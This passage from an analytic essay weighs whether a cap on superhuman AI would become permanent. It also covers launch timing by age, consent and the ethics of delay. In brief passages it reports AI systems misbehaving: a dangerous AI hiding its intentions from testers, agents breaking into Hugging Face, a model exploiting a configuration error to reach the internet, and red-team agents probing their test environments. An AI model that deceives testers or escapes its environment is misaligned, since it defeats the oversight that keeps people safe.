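Somebody has to decide when it is safe to lift a cap, and there may never be a clear moment to do so. Barnett doubts that companies could prove a new system safe in six months, or even in decades, because a dangerous AI might hide its intentions from the people testing it.

Lifting a cap could also become more frightening with time. Computing costs have halved every two to three years since 1945, and Barnett cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given result in image recognition about every nine months. If both trends continued through a ten-year cap, the same money would buy at least 100,000 times as much effective training by the end (own arithmetic). Developers could then make a large, sudden advance, and a government that foresaw this might prefer to extend the cap. The figure is probably too high, since a cap would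 reduce the demand for chips and the number of people looking for better methods. But the same money would still buy more effective training over time unless the cap also covered chips and research.

Bostrom adds that people often put off unpleasant things one day at a time. For example, a swimmer who has decided to go into cold water may still hesitate at the edge, which would make sense only if they discounted the future by about 50 percent a minute. Officials could likewise postpone a launch each time its date arrived.

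The same could happen even if every official were consistent. People in power are rarely very old or very ill, so they lose less by waiting than the average person, and by the time they are old, younger people have replaced them. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year. Under Bostrom's formula, the average person would wait about nine years. A committee whose members always had a yearly death rate of 0.4 percent, roughly that of a healthy 50-year-old in a rich country, would wait about 27 years (own arithmetic). The cap would last forever only if officials also kept raising their standards or kept backing out of planned launches.

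### A firm, a government or the whole world

How likely a pause is to become permanent depends on who imposes it. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company that uses up its lead on extra precautions, because its pause ends once a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to stop too. Without such an agreement, the pause can't last long, because leads are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

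A government moratorium can last longer, because it stops the domestic competitors who would otherwise end it. Bostrom sees less danger if officials adopt it as a practical measure than if it comes out of a mass movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence. After such a campaign, a politician who wanted to lift the ban would have to defend something voters had learned to find shocking. Bostrom suggests that a rule allowing any system that meets a safety standard might be better in theory, but he expects the standard to be hard to write precisely.

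An international prohibition is the cap most likely to become permanent. If every country obeyed it, nobody could show that a stronger system was safe and useful, and no government would fear falling behind. The loss of competition probably matters more than the loss of examples, since the Swiss kept their ban on genetically modified crops even as other countries harvested them. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

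People who want a long delay therefore need the kind of pause that is hardest to end. Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary and that America's lead over China is far too short to allow this, so he wants an international deal. Under his plan, if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. But that provision doesn't cover a successful deal, under which the pause could become entrenched. Bostrom mentions a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

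### Conditions that someone could meet

A cap would be easier to lift if the people imposing it agreed beforehand on what would end it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate on pausing AI, describes a pause that would last only until governments had set up a regulator. That condition is easy to check, and meeting a similar one ended the American pause in funding for gain-of-function research. But the new regulator could refuse every application, which is Barnett's third route to an indefinite ban.

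OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another approach in November 2026. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he wants laboratories to agree on a common ceiling, how to measure progress towards it, and what a developer must demonstrate before going past it. One measure would be perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. Exame notes two problems with this measure: each laboratory tests on different data, and later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier.

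OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. This is a lower bar than the proof of safety Barnett had in mind, and researchers could test for it. It may still take a long time to meet, since OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

Altman also wants society to decide how much smarter than people AI may become, according to a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Experiments can't answer that question, so a limit that depends on it could stay unchanged for as long as the public remains uneasy, even if every technical problem has been solved.

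### The company pauses of 2026

The best evidence that a cap on AI would not become entrenched is how quickly developers have resumed training after pausing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models for two weeks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported on 26 August that smaller training runs had resumed but the largest planned one had not.

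OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause ended too, when the company resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments and repaired the flaws they found. It also barred internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

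In early December, Anthropic was still delaying its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company has postponed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Smaller research projects have continued, which makes up for some of the lost time, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out.

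Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Its author still believes the company moved something, because the prospectus for its stock market listing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

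These pauses show that commercial pressure can end a company's pause within weeks, as Bostrom's account predicts. They are much weaker evidence about whether governments would lift a cap. OpenAI was fixing holes in its security and could decide for itself when it had fixed enough. A company bound by law would have to persuade someone else that superintelligence was safe enough to build, which is far harder to establish than that a configuration error has been fixed.

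### Whether countries would keep to a long cap

Barnett himself gives the strongest reason to expect a long cap to fail. A country that broke the agreement and built advanced AI could become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He compares this to tax havens, which survive repeated attempts to abolish them because each one profits from undercutting everyone else. Breaking the agreement would also get cheaper over time, since even if a ban on making chips raised the price of computing by 1,000 percent, progress in hardware could bring it back down in about ten years.

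Barnett concludes, though he is uncertain, that a cap could last more than a few decades only under something like a global police state. He fears that the distrust and corruption created by such a state would outlast the cap, much as East German political attitudes outlasted communism. A commenter on his essay replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up the cap rather than accept totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that the danger is plausible because about a quarter of humanity already lives in closed autocracies.

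If the critic is right, a permanent cap is unlikely, but an orderly end to the cap is not much more likely. Bostrom warns that some signatories might cheat and develop AI secretly. The first superhuman system could then come from a military laboratory that had skipped most of the safety work. Strong demand for AI lowers the chance that a cap lasts too long but raises the chance that it ends badly, so opponents of a cap can't count the full harm from both.

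### What a late end costs people now alive

Suppose governments plan a cap for ten years, and 2.5 percent of people die each year, as Bostrom assumes. If they lift it on time, 78 percent of the people now alive will see the end. If instead the cap survives its planned date and then has only a 5 percent chance of ending each year, the share who see the end is

e^(−0.025 × 10) × 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.025),

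or 52 percent. The first factor is the chance of surviving the planned ten years. The fraction is the chance that the cap ends before the person dies, once it has overrun (own arithmetic).

A 5 percent yearly chance of the cap being lifted is close to the rate at which American states have repealed their nuclear restrictions since 2016. Measured from when the states adopted those restrictions, the rate is nearer 1 percent a year, and at that rate only 22 percent of people now alive would see the cap lifted. At the actual death rate of 0.76 percent, the figure for a cap that ends on time rises to 93 percent and the figure for a 5 percent yearly chance rises to 80 percent, before allowing for the ageing of today's population (own arithmetic).

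People should accept much more risk to avoid a cap if it might outlast its planned term. If a cap ended after exactly ten years with a perfectly safe launch, a person alive today could expect about 1,100 more years of life on Bostrom's assumptions, and should prefer an immediate launch only if its risk were below about 21 percent. If the cap instead had a 5 percent chance of ending each year after the tenth, the person could expect about 750 more years, and the threshold would rise to 47 percent (own arithmetic).

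### When a permanent cap is as bad as extinction

On the impersonal view, a cap that lasts a few decades too long wastes very little of a future that could last for billions of years. But a permanent cap would fit the definition of an existential catastrophe if humanity needs superhuman AI for most of what it could achieve. Barnett finds it paradoxical that people who care about the long future would promote a policy with a significant chance of this result, although he doesn't consider a permanent pause particularly plausible.

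A one-point chance of permanence can then cancel a one-point cut in extinction risk. This assumes that a permanent cap and extinction lose about the same amount of value. More generally, let p₀ be the launch risk without a cap, p₁ the risk after a cap that ends, q the chance that the cap never ends, and f the share of the future's value that a permanent cap would lose. If nothing else threatens humanity, the cap is worthwhile when

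p₀ − p₁ > q × (f − p₁).

If a cap would cut the launch risk from 20 to 10 percent, and a permanent cap would lose all the value, the cap is worthwhile as long as the chance of it becoming permanent is below 11 percent. If a permanent cap would lose half the value, the limit rises to 25 percent. If it would lose less than a fifth, even a cap certain to be permanent would be better than launching at a 20 percent risk (own arithmetic).

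Many people would put f well below 1. Under a permanent cap, billions of people in each generation could still live good lives, with help from narrow tools and human-level AI. A later generation could also decide to lift the cap, whereas extinction is irreversible. People who think nearly all of the future's potential value lies in filling distant galaxies with life would put f close to 1. Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste supports them only if twice as many galaxies are about twice as good, an assumption Barnett doubts. If enforcing the cap required a global police state, f could exceed 1, because life under that state might be worse than no life at all.

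Even a temporary cap can do great harm if other dangers continue while it lasts. Suppose these dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction that a safe launch would end. If a cap halved the launch risk from 20 to 10 percent but lasted a century longer than planned, humanity would have an 81 percent chance of survival, compared with 80 percent for an immediate launch (own arithmetic, ignoring the danger during the planned part of the cap).

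## Who bears the cost of waiting and who may accept the risk

Most people who are 85 today would die before a ten-year cap ended, while almost all of today's children would survive it. Calculations that give everyone the average chance of dying leave out this difference.

### Why people of different ages want different dates

An old person may not live to see a later, safer launch, while a young one can usually wait for it. Bostrom concludes that no launch date is best for everyone. The table shows the date that would give people at each of four ages the longest expected life. It assumes that the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and that people who survive a launch live another 1,400 years on average. It also assumes that a person's yearly risk of dying is 0.4 percent at age 50 and doubles every eight years (own arithmetic).

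| Age now | Yearly risk of dying now | Best launch date | Launch risk on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.07% | In 23 years | 4% |
| 50 | 0.4% | In 14 years | 11% |
| 70 | 2.3% | In 6 years | 26% |
| 85 | 8.3% | In just under a year | 46% |

Only about one in 500 of today's 85-year-olds would live to see a launch on the 30-year-olds' date. A launch on the 85-year-olds' date would raise the 30-year-olds' risk of death from 4 percent to 46 percent.

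Poor people also have reason to want an earlier launch, as they did in Jones's model, because they have less to lose if it fails. But poverty affects the preferred date less than age does. At a 3 percent discount rate and the average death rate, someone should wait about five years if their life would become four times as good, and about nine if it would become only a quarter better (own arithmetic).

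The poor gain from an early launch only if the benefits reach them, and Covid-19 vaccines were slow to reach poor countries. Bostrom notes that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but leaves that question out of his paper.

### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom thinks this view favours faster AI development, because the old and the poor tend to benefit from it.

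Bostrom argues that people in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor countries, because they live so much longer. He is replying to the possible objection that people in poor countries might have more time to wait because their populations are young.

Giving priority to the old may change the launch date less than expected. Suppose half the population is 30 and the other half is 70, with the same risks as in the table. A planner who counts everyone's years equally would launch in about 10 years. Counting the 70-year-olds' years double moves the launch up to a little over 8 years, while counting the 30-year-olds' years double instead delays it to about 12 and a half (own arithmetic).

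It is also unclear whether the old are worse off. They have fewer years left, but they have already lived longer. Bostrom thinks the years a person has had are the wrong measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, when there is only one dose of the treatment. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it.

He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, people now around 80 may have the shortest expected lifespans, because the very old have already outlived most of their generation and the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. Giving priority to people with shorter lives would then favour speed in those countries. He is less sure about poor countries, where many children die young.

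This comparison uses the lifespans people would have without superhuman AI. If a launch failed and killed everyone, a child of five would have lived only five years, while an 80-year-old would have lived 80. A prioritarian who considers how lives actually turn out, as well as what people could expect beforehand, would therefore have a strong reason to avoid a failed launch for the sake of the young.

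### Whether seventy years are enough

The "full cup" view holds that living much beyond seventy adds little. It differs from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which gives priority to people who would otherwise not reach a normal lifespan. If 500 years became normal, the fair innings view would count more years as a fair share, but the full cup view would still see little value in living much beyond seventy.

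On the full cup view, years of life beyond seventy hardly count, so a successful launch is worth less. The young also need the most protection, because a failed launch could kill them before they reach seventy. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would then be significantly later.

If only the years before seventy counted, a 30-year-old choosing between launching now and never should accept a launch risk of no more than about 5 percent, instead of Bostrom's 97 percent (own arithmetic). With the death rates used above, a 30-year-old can already expect to live about 37.6 of those 40 years, and a successful launch would raise that to about 39.4. A better quality of life after the launch would raise the acceptable risk.

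Bostrom rejects the full cup view because good health could make a much longer life worth having. The study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over also supports him. The people who made decisions for these patients underestimated how much the patients wanted to go on living, and patients who were still alive a year later were even less willing to give up some of their remaining time for better health.

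These findings are good evidence against a limit at seventy, though they do not show whether a 500th year would be worth as much as an 81st. They also do not count against the fair innings view, because someone could agree that an 85-year-old would greatly enjoy another century and still think it unfair to risk a child's life to provide it.

### Asking before risking everyone's life

Even if everyone accepted the same calculation, someone would still need the right to act on it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, with a 1 percent chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. The passenger would refuse. Häggström adds that the driver at least asked, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives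 advanced AI may put at risk.

Häggström concedes that the taxi comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because a powerful model could do far more good than saving five minutes. He thinks the much larger number of lives at risk outweighs this. But if AI could give the passengers centuries of life, the dispute is also about the size of the benefit, and the example alone can't settle it.

Getting every person's consent to AI risk is not practical. A patient can refuse medical treatment, but if every person on Earth could veto a technology, hardly any large project would go ahead. Häggström therefore gives up on individual informed consent and asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

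In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström makes the condition more specific by calling agreement from "a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable minimum. He also accuses Bostrom of a "shockingly elitist mindset" for not mentioning consent. Bostrom partly answers this when he defends the surgery comparison, saying that an analysis of the odds can inform a choice without deciding who should make it. But that leaves open whose permission a developer should seek.

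Häggström expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. A reader of his essay replied that he would accept 1 percent and seriously consider 20 percent, and warned Häggström not to take the result of a vote for granted. Häggström admitted that his evidence was anecdotal.

People also differ in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk at which a person would still go ahead with AI, and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to every new model. If each release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases (own arithmetic). Voters would therefore need to agree to a total risk across all releases.

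Supporters of speed can reply that delay also kills people who never agreed to it. Each year 62 million people die, and nobody asks them whether they would have preferred the risk of a launch. If imposing a risk of death always requires consent, a cap seems to require it as much as a launch does.

The two cases differ somewhat, because voters who choose to wait this year can choose to launch next year, but a fatal launch cannot be undone. This is a good reason to treat waiting as the default while people decide, although those who die before the next vote will not benefit from a later launch.

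A majority vote would not remove the conflict between ages. Under the assumptions in the table, a 40-year-old, roughly the median age of the world's adults, would prefer to launch in about 19 years. By then about two thirds of today's 70-year-olds and nearly all of today's 85-year-olds would be dead (own arithmetic). A majority that chose to wait would have a reason to compensate the people it made wait, for example by paying for research on ageing. Children would have no vote, though they have the most to lose from an early launch.

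### Extinction compared with killing 97 percent

A commenter on LessWrong attacked Bostrom's 97 percent break-even risk by drawing on his footnote, which says that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The commenter imagined killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this horrifying, but in the now-or-never model it is exactly as good as a launch with a 97 percent risk of killing everyone, since both give the average person 42 more years.

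A commenter argued that, for anyone who cares even slightly about future people, Bostrom's gamble is worse than an imagined deal in which 97 percent of people die, because the surviving 3 percent, about 250 million people, could rebuild. Choosing the survivors at random would make the deal fairer, and sparing whole families would keep parents and children together, but the deal would still be horrifying.

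Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. It leaves out how the benefits are distributed and the possibility that extra years lose value in a long life, so he built more complicated models. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology progress, and that the lottery would produce extremely unequal lives even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

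The point about diminishing value is correct but does not answer the objection. It lowers the acceptable risk by the same amount in both gambles, because Bostrom's models, like Jones's, treat, say, a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Giving more weight to the worst-off lives also leaves the two gambles equal, as long as the calculation still adds up the outcomes for each person separately.

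A concern for equality does separate them, but it might favor extinction over a world with 250 million survivors, because extinction leaves nobody better off than anyone else. Few people would share that preference. The commenter also pointed out that the best launch time in the later timing models can carry a high risk. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, launching at the best time for existing people still carries a 32 percent risk. In the commenter's version, that means killing almost a third of humanity so that the rest can live much longer.

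Bostrom's best answer is the distinction between killing and letting technology progress. It is a better defense for a government that fails to stop a launch than for the company that launches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the example of someone who poisons a victim's meals when there is a 20 percent chance that the poison won't work. If the victim dies, the poisoner has killed him. A developer who launches a system despite a known risk of catastrophe is not trying to kill anyone, but could not excuse the catastrophe by saying that it had been uncertain.

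### Whether slowing AI is a form of murder

The investor Marc Andreessen places the moral burden on those who would slow AI. In a manifesto of October 2023, quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths the prevented AI could have averted are "a form of murder". A second article in Fortune (2023) called this a straw man, questioning whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine, and noted that AI might also end lives. The straw man objection is weaker now, because the bans that legislators proposed in 2026 would not target medical tools but would forbid the superhuman systems that Andreessen's allies expect to cure the most diseases.

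Murder normally involves killing someone on purpose, and people who support a cap do not want anybody to die of cancer. Most of us also judge failing to save a life less harshly than taking one. The encyclopedia entry *Killing and letting die* (2001) observes that people who give nothing to famine relief may feel guilty but do not think of themselves as murderers. If every preventable death were murder, Andreessen would also be guilty whenever he spent money on a luxury instead of on malaria treatment.

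Some philosophers doubt that the difference between killing and letting die matters in itself. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy drowning and lets him drown. Jones seems as bad as Smith. But Jones wants the boy dead and could save him at no risk to anyone, and neither is true of someone who supports a cap because they fear extinction.

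Warren Quinn's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, fits the AI case better. He thinks the right not to be harmed is harder to override than the right to be helped, but that an unjustified failure to help can still be as bad as an unjustified killing. On this view, supporters of a cap would need good reasons for letting people die, and developers would need much stronger reasons for risking everyone's life.

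A better argument than the one Andreessen gives is that a cap stops others from helping, rather than merely failing to help. Jeff McMahan describes a person who jumps from a burning building towards a safety net, which somebody then pulls away. Most people would call that killing. But the net is already in place and endangers nobody else, whereas a cap is more like stopping an ambulance from speeding through a crowd. The patient may die because of the delay, and whoever stopped the ambulance is accountable for that, but it isn't murder if the danger to the crowd was real.

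In a 1993 passage reproduced on the page *doing and allowing*, McMahan himself finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than a whole human life. Anyone who agrees should compare the expected deaths from launching with those from waiting. If a launch had a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, it would cause as many expected deaths as about 13 years of ordinary mortality. If slowing AI is murder whenever it leads to deaths, then launching too early must also be murder.

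### How drug regulators weigh the two kinds of death

Drug regulators face a similar tradeoff. If they approve a dangerous drug, it may kill the people who take it, but if they approve a good one late, some patients die waiting.

Regulators usually get more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for nausea, left more than 10,000 children worldwide with severe birth defects. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market, and Congress responded in 1962 by tightening the rules for new drugs. Families could see what thalidomide had done to their children, but the family of someone who dies a year before an effective drug arrives may never know that an earlier approval would have saved him.

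AIDS patients in the 1980s could name the experimental drugs they wanted, and in 1988 they protested outside the FDA's headquarters. The agency then made it easier to approve drugs for life-threatening diseases. Patients whom a superhuman AI might save are in a weaker position to protest, since nobody can yet name the drug they are missing.

Drug trials commonly allow a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm from approving useless drugs against the harm from rejecting good ones. They found that a limit of about 25 percent would be better for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, while prostate cancer called for a limit stricter than 2.5 percent. People close to death, like Bostrom's surgery patient, have good reason to accept worse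 odds.

Consent is a better reason to judge the two errors differently than visibility, which is a poor one. Patients who take an approved drug rely on the regulator's word that it is reasonably safe. A drug can also be tested on volunteers first and withdrawn if it turns out to be dangerous. The arthritis drug Vioxx was on the market for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. A superhuman AI that killed everyone could not be withdrawn afterwards.

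Drug law can also let people accept different levels of risk. A dying American who has run out of approved treatments can ask for an experimental one without putting his healthy neighbour at risk. But an 85-year-old who would accept a 46 percent risk from an AI launch can't take it alone, because the launch would put every 30-year-old at the same risk.
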